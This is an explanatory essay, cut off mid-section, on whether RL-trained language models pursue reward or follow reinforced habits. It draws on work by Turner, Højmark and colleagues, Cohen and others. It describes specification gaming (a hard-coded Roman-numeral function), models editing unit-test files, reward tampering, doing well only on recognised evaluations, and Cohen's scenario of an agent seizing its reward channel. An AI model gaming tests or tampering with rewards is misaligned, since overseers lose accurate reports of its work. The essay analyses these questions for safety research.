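# Do language models trained by reinforcement learning pursue reward itself, or follow habits that reward has strengthened?

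## What are the two explanations, and why is it hard to tell them apart?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, or parameters, so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model attempts tasks, some process scores the attempts, and the procedure adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring kinds of output more likely.

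Language models trained by reinforcement learning often do what scores well even when nobody asked for it. One explanation is that training has made the model pursue the score, or the approval of whatever assigns the score. The other is that training has only strengthened habits in the situations where they scored well, and the model follows them without regard to the score.

### How a score changes a model

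A policy is the trained model viewed as a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible outputs for each input. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a paper on training without reference answers, uses $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives the output $y$ to the prompt $x$. The reward is the number that training assigns to an output and uses to update the policy. The grader is the process that scores outputs, which can be a set of automatic tests, an evaluation script, or a reward model (a second model trained to predict human ratings). Training searches for parameters that maximize the expected reward, but this doesn't establish whether anything inside the resulting model represents reward.

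A model trained on curated examples learns by copying them. In reinforcement learning, the model learns by trial and error. *TritonRL* (2025) stresses that reward is the only guide in this process, so a mistake in the grader directly affects what the model learns. The paper concerns programs for graphics processors, where models had passed the tests by calling ready-made library modules instead of writing the low-level code the task required.

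A small invented case will serve for the rest of the discussion. The task is to write a function that converts whole numbers to Roman numerals. The grader consists of three unit tests, short checks that run the program on a fixed input and compare the result with an expected output. The expected outputs are IV for 4, IX for 9 and, because somebody mistyped, MCMXCVI for 1994. (It should be MCMXCIV.) No correct converter can pass all three tests, but this program can:

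```python
def to_roman(n):
    if n == 4:
        return "IV"
    if n == 9:
        return "IX"
    if n == 1994:
        return "MCMXCVI"
```

Programmers call this hard-coding. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) includes a scoring guide that describes it as code that looks up the given inputs literally, or runs through a chain of conditions keyed to them, whereas a genuine solution would implement a general algorithm. An honest statement that the task is impossible also counts as good behaviour under the guide, but it would earn no reward from our three tests.

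Now the update. *F-GRPO* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the policy generates several complete responses to the same prompt and each receives one of two rewards, typically 1 for a correct response and 0 or −1 for an incorrect one. "Correct" in practice means whatever the grader accepts. Say the model makes eight attempts. Six are proper converters, which fail the third test and get 0. Two are hard-coded and get 1. The average reward is 0.25. A widely used family of methods subtracts this average from each reward, which gives an advantage $A_i$ of +0.75 for each hard-coded program and −0.25 for each proper one, and then moves the parameters in the direction

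$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_{i=1}^{8} A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid x),$$

where $o_i$ is the $i$-th attempt. (Many versions also rescale the advantages.) The hard-coded programs become a little more likely and the proper converters a little less. Repeat this over many similar tasks and hard-coding can become the normal response.

The formula contains the prompt, the attempts and the advantages computed from their rewards, but no term for the reason behind an attempt. If one of the two hard-coded programs came from habit and the other from reasoning about the tests, both would still get an advantage of +0.75.

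*Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward. Language models usually receive a single reward at the end, so everything the model writes while working on its Roman-numeral function belongs to one episode. But episodes don't always match transcripts. If the model then checks its work and receives a separate reward for the check, the check is a separate episode.

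### Two accounts of one program

Suppose that the trained model now hard-codes the answers whenever it meets such a task. On the habit account, training has left it with a reinforced heuristic, which is a habit that was strengthened because it earned reward in certain contexts. The habit runs without regard to reward. Features of the situation, perhaps a visible test file with a handful of expected values and a first draft that fails one of them, make the model likely to write a chain of conditions next. No part of this computation has to represent a grader. The LessWrong post *physics of rl toy scaling laws for the emergence of reward* describes the extreme case, a model that has memorised a table of good actions for every training environment. Such a model could earn high reward without representing the concept of reward, a possibility central to Alex Turner's 2022 argument that reward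 is not what trained models aim at.

Habits can attach to cues that developers never meant to supply. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* discusses developers who want a model to give up when a task cannot be done. They build environments in which, for example, the prompt mentions a code repository that does not exist, and they reward the model for replying that it cannot be found. But the model may learn from these environments when stopping can earn reward and when only continuing can, and then keep working on an impossible task that lacks the familiar signs.

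The rival account is reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. (A model's "beliefs" here are information in the model that shapes what it does, and the term need not imply anything about consciousness.) On this account, the model writes the hard-coded program because it has the information that three comparisons decide the score and that the third contains a wrong value.

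The two explanations predict different behavior when the model is given different information. For example, if a reward-seeking model is told that a hundred hidden tests with correct answers will decide the score, it should write a real converter. A model with the habit should keep writing its chain of conditions despite this information, as long as the cues that trigger the habit are there. The training record contains only a prompt, a program and a reward of 1, which would be the same for either model.

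The problem is older than language models. Højmark and colleagues describe a reinforcement-learning agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin and learned to run to the right, where the coin always was. They also describe an image classifier for pneumonia that had learned to recognise which hospital took the X-ray. Both performed well on their training cases. Good behaviour in a language model is similarly ambiguous whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend, because a model that follows the developers' intention and a model that follows the grader then produce the same outputs.

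Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and it sometimes mentions a grader. But this reasoning may not show which explanation is correct. Højmark and colleagues caution that a model can act on beliefs about its grader without stating them, and that the reasoning it does write often doesn't correspond clearly to its final action.

### What a model did, and why it did it

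Much of the confusion in this debate comes from the phrase "reward hacking", which covers two kinds of behaviour. Specification gaming is satisfying the letter of a task or test in a way its designers did not intend, as the hard-coded converter does. Reward tampering is changing the process that computes, stores or reports the reward. A model would be tampering if it opened the test file and deleted the third test, or replaced the whole file with one that always reports success. Redwood Research trained two models on coding tasks with a reward that depended only on whether the tests accepted the solution, and Højmark and colleagues report that both learned to modify the unit-test files directly. Some cases are hard to classify. A program that resets the clock used to measure its own speed could reasonably be called either.

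"Reward-seeking" describes what a behaviour depends on, not which behaviour it is. Tampering therefore doesn't prove reward-seeking, because editing a test file can be a habit, just as hard-coding can.

The companion post to *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of gaming without reward-seeking. The Python testing tool pytest lets a programmer mark a test so that the tool skips it, and a model might have learned always to add this mark to difficult tests. It would cheat reliably without needing to reason about the reward process. A model can also seek reward without gaming. If our Roman-numeral grader had a large set of accurate hidden tests, a reward-seeking model that knew this would write a correct converter. In a discussion under *physics of rl toy scaling laws for the emergence of reward*, the post's author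 suggests that a reward-seeker might even behave well in unfamiliar settings, if it decides what to do by considering what a good reward model would reward there.

Cheating by a finished model also does not show that training rewarded cheating. The LessWrong post *confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes exploiting a badly specified training reward from cheating on a task set in the prompt. Either can occur without the other. A training reward might favour more flattery than the developers wanted, or more use of the word "genuinely", and a model that exploited this would not be cheating on a task. Conversely, training on documents about reward hacking can induce cheating. Some also speculate that persistence learned from well-specified rewards generalises into cheating when a task is too hard. So a user who receives the hard-coded converter from a commercial coding assistant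 learns little about the training that produced this behaviour.

How widely a model cheats is some evidence of whether it pursues reward itself, though I would not rely on it alone. Højmark and colleagues expect models that use sophisticated, generalised hacks to be broad reward-seekers more often than models with a single trick. Models seem to differ a good deal in how readily hacking spreads from one problem to others. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which draws on about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, supervised training (copying examples) spread it much more readily in OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models than in Alibaba's Qwen 3 models.

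A commenter under *physics of rl toy scaling laws for the emergence of reward* considered defining reward-seeking by its generality across environments, but rejected the idea because arithmetic probably generalises very well too and is not reward-seeking.

### From habit to pursuit

The two explanations are best seen as the ends of a range. A model that skips difficult tests by rote is near one end. Next comes a model with a more general tendency to make every visible test pass, by whatever edit works. Further along is a model that, in Redwood Research's words, pursues "a heuristic sense of scoring well on the task". A model at the far end would overwrite the number used to update its parameters, even if the tests failed and the logged score stayed low. The essay presents its categories as idealisations that real systems are unlikely to match. Højmark and colleagues likewise say that reward-seeking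 has no sharp boundary, because awareness of being in training or under evaluation comes in degrees. They do exclude clear cases at the low end, such as the agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that circled endlessly and crashed into targets for points instead of finishing the race.

A single model can also fall at different points in different contexts. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that relies on rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary chat but reasons explicitly about graders on multi-step tasks that resemble its training environments. They therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a specified range of inputs.

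Reward-seeking can be terminal, where the model pursues reward or the grader's approval for its own sake, or instrumental, where approval serves some other aim, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later. A terminal reward-seeker would hard-code the Roman numerals because passing is its aim, while an instrumental one would do so because a failing score might lead training to change it. While a grader is present, both base their behaviour on what they believe the grader rewards. The definition that Højmark and colleagues use covers both.

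### Where the difference shows

Which explanation is right matters in practice because models also work where grading is absent, wrong or different from what it was in training. If every task had an accurate grader, the question would matter mostly to theorists.

A user might ask for the same Roman-numeral function with three worked examples and no tests, when nobody will score the result. A model with the hard-coding habit may still write the chain of conditions if the examples look enough like a test file, and will probably write an ordinary converter if they don't. A reward-seeker's behavior is harder to predict, because the approval it tracks is undefined here. Redwood Research acknowledges this ambiguity and adds that such a model may well act as though it were still in training. Højmark and colleagues point out that an instrumental reward-seeker has no reason to keep satisfying graders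 that can no longer affect the outcomes it cares about.

The two explanations predict different behavior when a flawed grader is of an unfamiliar kind, such as a second model that reads a written report and never runs the code. The old habit doesn't apply there, whereas a reward-seeker that understands the new grader can aim for a report that looks correct. A reward-seeker and a habit-following model should also behave differently when developers repair a flawed reward, because the reward-seeker can change its behavior as soon as its beliefs about the grader change, and a habit can't be changed this way.

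Redwood Research suspects that rote patterns, such as hard-coding answers to faulty tests, are less dangerous than reward-seeking because they are less ambitious and stay coherent only in familiar circumstances. They are also easier to catch by testing, since a reward-seeker that recognises an evaluation may do well on it for the same reason that it did well in training. The standard remedy is to add training cases where the proxy and the true objective differ. Højmark and colleagues argue that this may fail, because a model that correctly anticipates what the grader wants in the new cases earns full reward on them and so is not penalised.

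## Why might training produce habits rather than pursuit of reward?

Researchers in reinforcement learning have usually described reward as the agent's goal. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025), a paper on agents that take account of how much computation they use, states in passing that the reward signal specifies the agent's goals. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher who publishes online as TurnTrout, wrote his doctorate on reinforcement learning theory and says he believed this too. In 2022 he argued against it in *Reward is not the optimization target*, the source of much of the habit account. His argument is based on how reward changes a model's parameters.

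### Reward as a multiplier

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) describes REINFORCE, an algorithm that Williams published in 1992, as gradient ascent on expected reward. The algorithm keeps moving the parameters in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. For one prompt $x$, the expected reward is

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y).$$

Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$, and the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. So

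$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

This is an average over the model's own outputs. Nobody can compute it over every possible program, so the algorithm samples an output, scores it and uses that one term as an estimate. Most versions first subtract a baseline $b$, such as the average of 0.25 in our example. The subtraction makes the estimate less noisy, and it leaves the average direction alone because the probabilities always sum to 1 and the baseline's contributions cancel. The update for one sampled output is then

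$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, a number that developers choose to set the size of the steps.

Suppose our model hard-codes the Roman numerals with probability 0.10. For simplicity, suppose also that a single parameter, the logit $z$, controls this probability through $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The gradient of $\log p$ with respect to $z$ is $1-p$, or 0.90. The model happens to hard-code, the three tests pass and the reward is 1. With a baseline of 0 and a learning rate of 0.5, the logit rises by 0.5 × 1 × 0.90 = 0.45, from about −2.20 to −1.75. This raises the probability of hard-coding from 0.10 to about 0.148. Five more such successes would raise it above one half.

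Reward enters this calculation only as a multiplier. A reward of 2 would double the step, and so would a learning rate of 1. A reward of 0 would leave the logit unchanged unless there were a baseline. With a baseline of 0.25, a failed hard-coded attempt would lower the probability of hard-coding to about 0.090. In *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation*, the agent observes its reward at every step. A language model in training usually doesn't observe its reward, which goes only to the procedure that updates its parameters.

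Newer methods keep the same basic calculation and add to it. *From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains models to use visual tools and rewards only a correct final answer. It divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in its group, which would turn +0.75 into about +1.73 and −0.25 into about −0.58 for the eight attempts in our example. The method also limits how much a single update gains by shifting a probability, and it penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

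### Pizza, trash and the button

Turner gives the example of a person who eats pizza with friends after work. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and the brain strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, such as the thoughts that seeing friends will be fun, that the shop is nearby, and that ordering at a till means taking out a wallet. These thoughts are about friends, pizza and money, and reward strengthens them without creating new thoughts about reward. If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, that thought would also have grown stronger, and enough repetition could produce somebody who cares about reward for its own sake. Turner considers this the most direct path to pursuing reward, but it only works if reward already motivates the person's decisions.

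He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it earns a lot of reward and also reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. If our coding model were a reward optimizer, then given the choice, it would reliably claim a full score without writing a program rather than write a working converter that nobody will score. The definition concerns only choices, so an agent could meet it without representing reward internally. By contrast, reward-seeking as Højmark and colleagues define it requires the agent to represent a grader but doesn't require it to put reward above everything else.

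Turner suggests replacing the word "reward", which brings pleasure to mind, with "cognition-updater". In his essay's central example, a person trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led the AI to put the trash away, such as recognising trash near the centre of view and then grabbing it. Later the AI becomes capable enough to understand that the button causes these updates, and it considers pressing the button itself. Doing so would make it more likely to press again, but it has no evident reason to want that, because training has strengthened its decisions about trash and never a decision made for the sake of an update.

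The AI may even have a reason not to press the button. If it cares about getting trash put away, it can foresee that pressing the button would make it care about the button instead and leave the trash on the floor. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, adds that such an AI would probably still want control of the button, to stop people from changing its values. So the AI might try to take the button even if Turner is right about what it wants.

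Turner also thinks that a reward function, such as one that gives a reward of 1 for trash in the can, is better understood as a schedule of reinforcement than as a statement of how good each outcome is. The most prominent case that doesn't fit the usual reading, he says, is reward shaping, where developers give extra reward for intermediate steps. He therefore advises developers to work out which computations a given schedule will build, instead of looking for a reward function that would be safe to maximise.

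Pursuit of reward and strengthened habits are easy to confuse. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a model that gets one reward for a correct answer and another for putting the answer in a box. The problems are too hard for the model, so its format score rises to the maximum while its accuracy stays near zero. The guide explains that the model will "chase" whichever reward is within reach, but strengthened habits explain the same result without assuming that the model pursues reward. Boxed wrong answers were common among the model's attempts and earned the format reward, so training made them more common. Correct answers were so rare that training had little chance to strengthen them.

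Turner objects to comparing the model with people who work for money. He points out that such people already want money, whereas reward initially changes the model without the model wanting it.

The essay originally said that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. Turner corrected this in November 2022, because updates can also create new computations. He still expects new computations to build on existing ones. For example, a person who already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can easily learn to run from large furry animals in general.

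### Which motive grows stronger?

The formula allows a more exact version of the argument. Suppose that our model arrives at the hard-coded program by one of two lines of thought. With probability $q$ it thinks about the grader, and otherwise it follows a habit. Both lines end in the same program and earn the same reward $r$. With a baseline of 0, the logit for thinking about the grader rises by $\eta r(1-q)$ when the model has taken that line, and falls by $\eta r q$ when it has followed the habit. The average change is

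$$q\cdot\eta r(1-q)\;-\;(1-q)\cdot\eta r q\;=\;0.$$

If $q$ is 0.2, for example, a learning rate of 0.5 and a reward of 1 give a rise of 0.40 one time in five and a fall of 0.10 four times in five. These changes cancel on average, so hard-coding becomes more common while the expected mix of motives behind it stays the same. *BOW* (2025), a paper on training language models to reason about likely next words, proves the related result that the expected learning signal for the reasoning is zero when only the answer earns reward and the answer does not depend on the reasoning.

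Real models don't divide neatly into two lines of thought with a single number setting the mix, and chance can change the mix in any single run. But the calculation shows two weak points in the argument. First, if $q$ starts at zero it stays there, so it matters a great deal whether a model thinks about reward at all when reinforcement learning begins. Second, the average change in $q$ is zero only because both lines of thought earn the same reward. If thinking about the grader earns even slightly more, $q$ goes up on average.

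Some experimental evidence suggests that training can strengthen the reasoning behind an answer separately from the answer's score. ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout report in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* that a model became more prone to specification gaming even though its training outcomes were perfectly labeled, and even when the test problems came from the same distribution as the training problems. They used a form of context distillation, in which a model trains on outputs that it produced under a different prompt. A later analysis of the written reasoning found that the model mentioned a test case in 50% of the samples, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32%, and noticed that one of the tests was wrong in 20%. The natural reading is that the model learned to focus on tests from reasoning that happened to accompany good answers. Ordinary reinforcement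 learning doesn't swap the prompt, though, so the result shows that the effect is possible but not how large it usually is.

### The premise that Turner withdrew

Turner argued in 2022 that for reward to become a system's main goal, reward-seeking would probably have to take hold early in training, when the system doesn't yet know that reward exists. People, similarly, come to value their friends and interests long before they learn that the brain has a reward system. Turner also compared reward to an irrelevant feature of the agent's surroundings. Suppose an agent works in a room with blue walls. Nobody worries that it will think "if putting trash away will lead to the wall being blue, then do it" and come to pursue blue walls. Turner saw no more reason to expect an early-stage agent to think "if putting trash away will lead to reward, then do it" and have that thought strengthened.

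In a 2025 follow-up, Turner withdrew this premise. He had been picturing a robot that learns everything from the button, and had not understood what pretraining does. A language model has read about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before its first reinforcement-learning update. In terms of the calculation above, $q$ does not start at zero. (The 2022 essay did contain a warning that he had not yet analysed what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model.)

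He now gives three reasons for considering direct reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. Pretraining teaches models a stereotype that smart AIs always seek reward, and a model that identifies itself as a smart AI may imitate it. It also looks easy to deliberately make a language model prioritize reward, either by instructing it to or by training it on outputs it produced under such an instruction. Finally, since models already have the concept of reward, reinforcement can strengthen whatever parts of them seek it.

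The third reason applies the 2022 argument to a model in which some computations already concern reward. If updates strengthen the computations active when reward arrives, they also strengthen any of those computations that concern reward. The stereotype is a different worry, because a model could learn it from its training text and act on it even if reward-focused thinking had never been rewarded.

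Turner still maintains that the definition of reward does not make it the optimization target, and that reward functions in realistic settings do not represent goals. He says both points would hold even if somebody trained a reward optimizer. He also still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce one, and has published criteria for judging that prediction.

Turner's argument leaves more room for reward-seeking than the title of his essay might suggest. He accepts that current models often game specifications and that they aim at things like passing the tests. He doesn't count this as reward optimization, by which he means trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake. But Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking includes a model that hard-codes the Roman numerals because it has worked out which three values the tests compare. Turner's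 argument applies mostly to the extreme case, in which a model would overwrite the reward number itself, and much less to intermediate cases like this one.

### Algorithms that plan

The update formula describes only one family of learning algorithms. AIXI, a theoretical agent that computes which actions will bring the most future reward, is an extreme example of a different kind. Turner agrees that AIXI would kill everyone and seize its own reward channel, but he considers this irrelevant in practice because, as far as he knows, no real training process approaches AIXI as it improves. In 2023 he added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly instead of planning with a model of the environment. This family includes REINFORCE and PPO, a later method that developers have used widely on language models.

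AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, is harder to explain as following habits. It trains a network to estimate how promising a position is, and before each move it searches through possible continuations, using the network's estimates wherever the search stops. The essayist gwern argues that such a system plainly optimizes reward. The network is a shortcut for the search, and a search that goes deep enough reaches the ends of games, where actual rewards replace the estimates and correct their errors. Because only winning is rewarded, programs of this type give up pieces or territory when they are ahead to secure the win, which a program with a habit of capturing pieces wouldn't do.

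Turner replied that the trained system pursues something that accompanied reward in the past, such as winning. He would agree with gwern if most of the system's computation came from searching directly on the reward signal. A footnote in his essay also uses the share of computation that comes from search at run time as the criterion.

Part of this dispute is about words. In chess the reward is the win, so no game could show whether AlphaZero pursues the reward or the win. Turner's own test would require a choice between winning and getting the score without winning, and a search over legal moves never offers that choice. Restricting the claim to policy-gradient methods is reasonable for language models, since developers mostly train them that way. But the restricted claim covers only the model, not everything people build around it. A product that generates sixteen answers and returns the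 one a reward model scores highest does optimize a reward, whether or not the model that wrote them does.

Gwern also objects that a learning rule that doesn't plan can produce a policy that does, just as evolution produced people who plan. Restricting the essay to model-free methods doesn't answer this objection. Suppose there are two levers, and only the left one gives reward. A small network trained with REINFORCE and given no input learns to pull the left lever. If someone swaps the levers after training ends, it keeps pulling left indefinitely. A second network is trained with the same algorithm, but it sees its past pulls and rewards, and the levers are swapped often. After a swap, this network pulls the wrong lever a few times and then switches, even when training has ended and its parameters are fixed. REINFORCE has no model of the levers, but the policy it produced keeps track of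 which one gives reward.

So the update formula alone doesn't show that the trained model won't pursue reward. Turner allowed for something like this in 2022, when he wrote that some reinforcement-learning algorithm might produce reward optimizers. It is less clear what the example shows about motives. Gwern observes that a one-line rule could replace the second network by repeating the last pull if enough recent pulls were rewarded and switching otherwise. That rule would itself be a habit, with reward history as its cue. The example also has no task apart from getting the reward, so the choice in Turner's definition cannot arise. Much like the second network, a coding model that tries another approach after seeing a test fail could be pursuing reward or following a habit.

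### Selection for high reward

Training keeps what scores well and weakens what doesn't. Turner agrees that this selects for models that pursue reward, but argues that the resulting models need not pursue it. Evolution selected organisms for inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, success in passing on their genes, including through relatives), but it did not produce organisms that aim for it. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever goes along with it. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects equally for pursuing reward, reaching the goal and reaching red things.

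The second answer depends on the word "exactly". In the Roman-numeral task, a model that tries to write a proper converter earns 0, so selection there does distinguish between models that pursue the developers' intention and models that pursue reward. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who commented on the essay, expects this to happen generally. He argues that once a model understands the world well, a policy of choosing whatever should lead to reward will tend to beat one of trying to complete the task, and training will come to favour it. Lukas Finnveden adds that the gap doesn't have to be large. When people rate a model's answers, the model can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer the rater will like best.

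Steve Byrnes and Richard Ngo object that a model may not explore enough during training to learn to pursue reward. Early in training, reward and task completion may coincide in nearly everything the model has tried, so it may learn to pursue task completion. A capable model might then avoid experiences that would change that goal. Ngo thinks an agent could settle on some other goal even without deliberately avoiding anything, because it hasn't tried everything. Byrnes accepts Finnveden's point when other things are equal, but notes that they often aren't, because details of the training method can favour one policy over another that earns slightly more reward.

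Turner makes a similar case about the theorems guaranteeing that certain algorithms reach a reward-maximising policy. These theorems assume that the agent keeps trying every action. If they applied to people, everyone would eventually travel to the far side of the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug. A real agent that tried everything at least once would soon destroy itself. The update formula supports his argument, because an output that the model never samples contributes nothing to the update. If no attempt in training overwrites the stored reward, training cannot directly strengthen overwriting. Turner concedes that an AI that hit the button by chance early on would become more likely to hit it again. He advises keeping the button out of reach until the AI can foresee what pressing it would do.

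Limited exploration is more likely to keep a model from learning to exploit rare, spectacular opportunities for reward than common, small ones. A model may never find a way to overwrite its reward, but it will encounter faulty tests and raters with predictable tastes many times. Even in these common cases, getting more reward than an honest policy isn't enough to establish reward-seeking, because a habit of hard-coding test answers also gets more reward.

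The evidence from people is mixed too. Turner thinks people are trained by something like reinforcement learning, yet most don't devote their lives to stimulating their own reward circuits. Christiano replies that human brains do much more than search for behaviour that earns high reward, so the comparison shows little about a system trained on reward alone. Turner also weakens his own case in a footnote, where he says he thinks most people who weren't very hungry would choose pleasure without pizza over pizza without pleasure.

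Another reply is that even if each update only strengthens local habits, researchers want high reward and select for it. They compare algorithms and settings, keep the models and methods that perform best, and replace methods that stall short of high reward. Turner thinks this pressure is probably too weak to produce policies that care about reward. Researchers also choose methods that are cheap and work across many domains, and they can only compare results. This selection would favour a reward-seeker if thinking about the grader earned more reward than a good stock of habits, which is most likely where tasks are too varied for any habit to fit them all.

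## Why might training produce a model that pursues reward itself?

Turner's argument is about what the update strengthens, while an older argument is about what an agent must have worked out if it is already very good at earning reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that a computer program typically produces the reward, so an agent that seeks to maximize reward may have an incentive to tamper with the program or its output. The paper finds no principled reason why an advanced learning system designed to maximize reward couldn't see, as people can, how tampering would raise the reward.

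Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne made the argument's assumptions explicit in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, a 2022 article in *AI Magazine*. Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford, explained the argument step by step in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

### The box and the camera

Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. A camera watches the box, and an agent receives the number the camera reads as its reward. So far, the camera has always read the number on the box correctly, so the agent's past rewards fit two hypotheses. Reward could be the number on the box or the number the camera reads. Cohen calls the first hypothesis the distal model and the second the proximal model.

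The agent can test the two models by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model. The agent then does best by controlling what the camera sees. In their summary for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter add that more energy can always reduce the remaining risk that something damages the camera. The agent would therefore compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth.

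This example assumes that the box's number is correct. The trouble arises because that number has to reach the agent through some physical process. Cohen therefore dislikes the term "specification gaming", which suggests that more careful specification would have solved the problem.

The argument needs six assumptions:

1. An agent above a certain level of competence forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as people would.
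2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't start with a strong bias towards the distal model.
4. Testing the two models costs it little.
5. Some course of action open to it would give it enough power to secure its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent beats a weaker one at any game it is possible to win.

Cohen accepts that some of these assumptions can fail. A chess program probably violates the third, because "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than a model in which a computer on planet Earth simulates the game and evaluates the result. An agent that maximizes only its next few rewards can violate the fourth, because an experiment would take up too much of that short period. Cohen has also designed an agent that violates the second. In the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, he asks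 whether technical researchers can design advanced agents that violate the assumptions.

The argument depends mostly on its assumption about planning. An agent that chooses actions by predicting how much reward they will bring is already a reward-seeker, so the argument mainly describes what a very capable reward-seeker would do. Turner can accept all of it, as he accepted that AIXI would seize its reward channel, and still deny that training produces such agents.

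Cohen gives two reasons to expect training to produce a model that pursues reward itself. First, he imagines an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, fifty rounds of each. To do well, the agent has to find out in the first few rounds what counts as success in the current game, so it must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about what to aim for. Second, he doubts that an agent could maximize reward far better than any person without trying to.

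Cohen makes an exception for narrowly trained systems. He also says that "it believes reward comes from winning at chess" and "it just wants to win at chess" describe the same agent. This removes part of his disagreement with Turner, because Turner's system, which pursues something that accompanied reward in the past, is in Cohen's terms an agent with a very strong bias towards the distal model. They still disagree about whether training leaves such a bias in place.

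Turner pointed out that evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced people who mostly want other things. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and works only through real lives. Sperm banks, for example, haven't existed long enough for evolution to adapt human motives to them. A learning algorithm with a model of the world could test a policy in simulations of such new situations and correct it before they arise. The model-free methods that developers use on language models don't do this by themselves, but adding new training tasks can have some of the same effect.

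Cohen's agent observes its reward, so it can run the experiment with the paper and see the result. A language model in training usually can't observe its reward, but training can run a similar experiment without the model intending it. In the Roman-numeral task, the mistyped third test plays the same role as the paper because it separates writing a correct converter from passing the tests. Only passing the tests earns reward. The model could learn a general lesson from this, to satisfy whatever does the checking, or a local one, to write chains of conditions in tasks that look like this. The reward fits both lessons equally well, so training needs more than one kind of task to distinguish between them.

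### One strategy for many graders

Højmark and colleagues argue that tracking the grader's preferences is a general strategy that scores well across many environments (kinds of task, each together with its grader). They therefore expect further reinforcement learning to make models more likely to discover this strategy and rely on it. In their measurements of OpenAI's o3, grader-following trended upward on some tasks. They also expect models that know more about their own situation to find the strategy more readily, even with the same amount of training.

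Suppose our coding model trains in four environments. The first is the Roman-numeral task. In the second, a script checks a single spreadsheet cell. In the third, a reward model scores a written summary, and in the fourth, a clock measures how fast a program runs. The chain of conditions earns reward only in the first environment, and a habit of writing confident summaries earns it only in the third. Asking "what will check this, and what would pass?" might help in all four. If strengthening the tendency to ask this in one environment also strengthens it in the others, that tendency gets updates from all four, while each habit gets updates from only one.

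Developers are training models in increasingly varied environments. Epoch AI, a research organisation, interviewed people in the field and found that maths and coding tasks came first, but that office work, such as navigating Salesforce and filing reports, is now growing significantly. Interviewees also consistently named robustness against reward hacking as a key mark of an environment's quality. Greater variety gives a model more places where pursuing reward itself is rewarded, though better graders reduce the advantage of that strategy over doing the task as intended.

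A strategy that earns slightly more reward can still lose for a long time if the model rarely tries it. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a 2026 post from the AI safety group Geodesic, studies this with a toy model in which each type of attempt has its own logit. On average, an update moves that logit by the probability of the attempt times its advantage, which is its average reward minus the average across all attempts. In one of the post's examples, faithful attempts succeed 80% of the time and attempts that game the task always succeed, so their average rewards are 0.8 and 1. Suppose half of all attempts are faithful, 1% game the task and the rest fail. The average reward is then 0.41, so the average update raises the logit for faithful attempts by 0.5 × 0.39, or 0.195, and the logit for gaming by 0.01 × 0.59, or about 0.006.

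So the model learns the faithful solution first. Once nearly all its attempts are faithful, their advantage is close to zero, but gaming still has an advantage of almost 0.2, so the model slowly shifts towards gaming. In this example, smooth updates and unlimited training always lead the model to the strategy with the highest reward.

If two motives earn exactly the same reward and some other attempts earn less, training increases the lead of whichever motive was more common at the start. This suggests that a rare habit of thinking about the grader won't spread merely by doing as well as the alternatives. In the earlier calculation, the expected mix of motives stayed the same because the mix had its own parameter and the calculation left out failed attempts.

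### A toy model of the competition

Geodesic's model has one task and fixed rewards. Habits improve with practice, though, and a habit that improves enough can wipe out the lead that made reward-seeking attractive. *Physics of RL*, the 2026 LessWrong post that earlier supplied the example of a memorised table of actions, adds both learning and multiple environments. Its author sorts every attempt into one of two classes, according to whether the model reasons about the grading process and acts on that reasoning. The expected reward in one environment is

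$$R = p\,s + (1-p)\,l,$$

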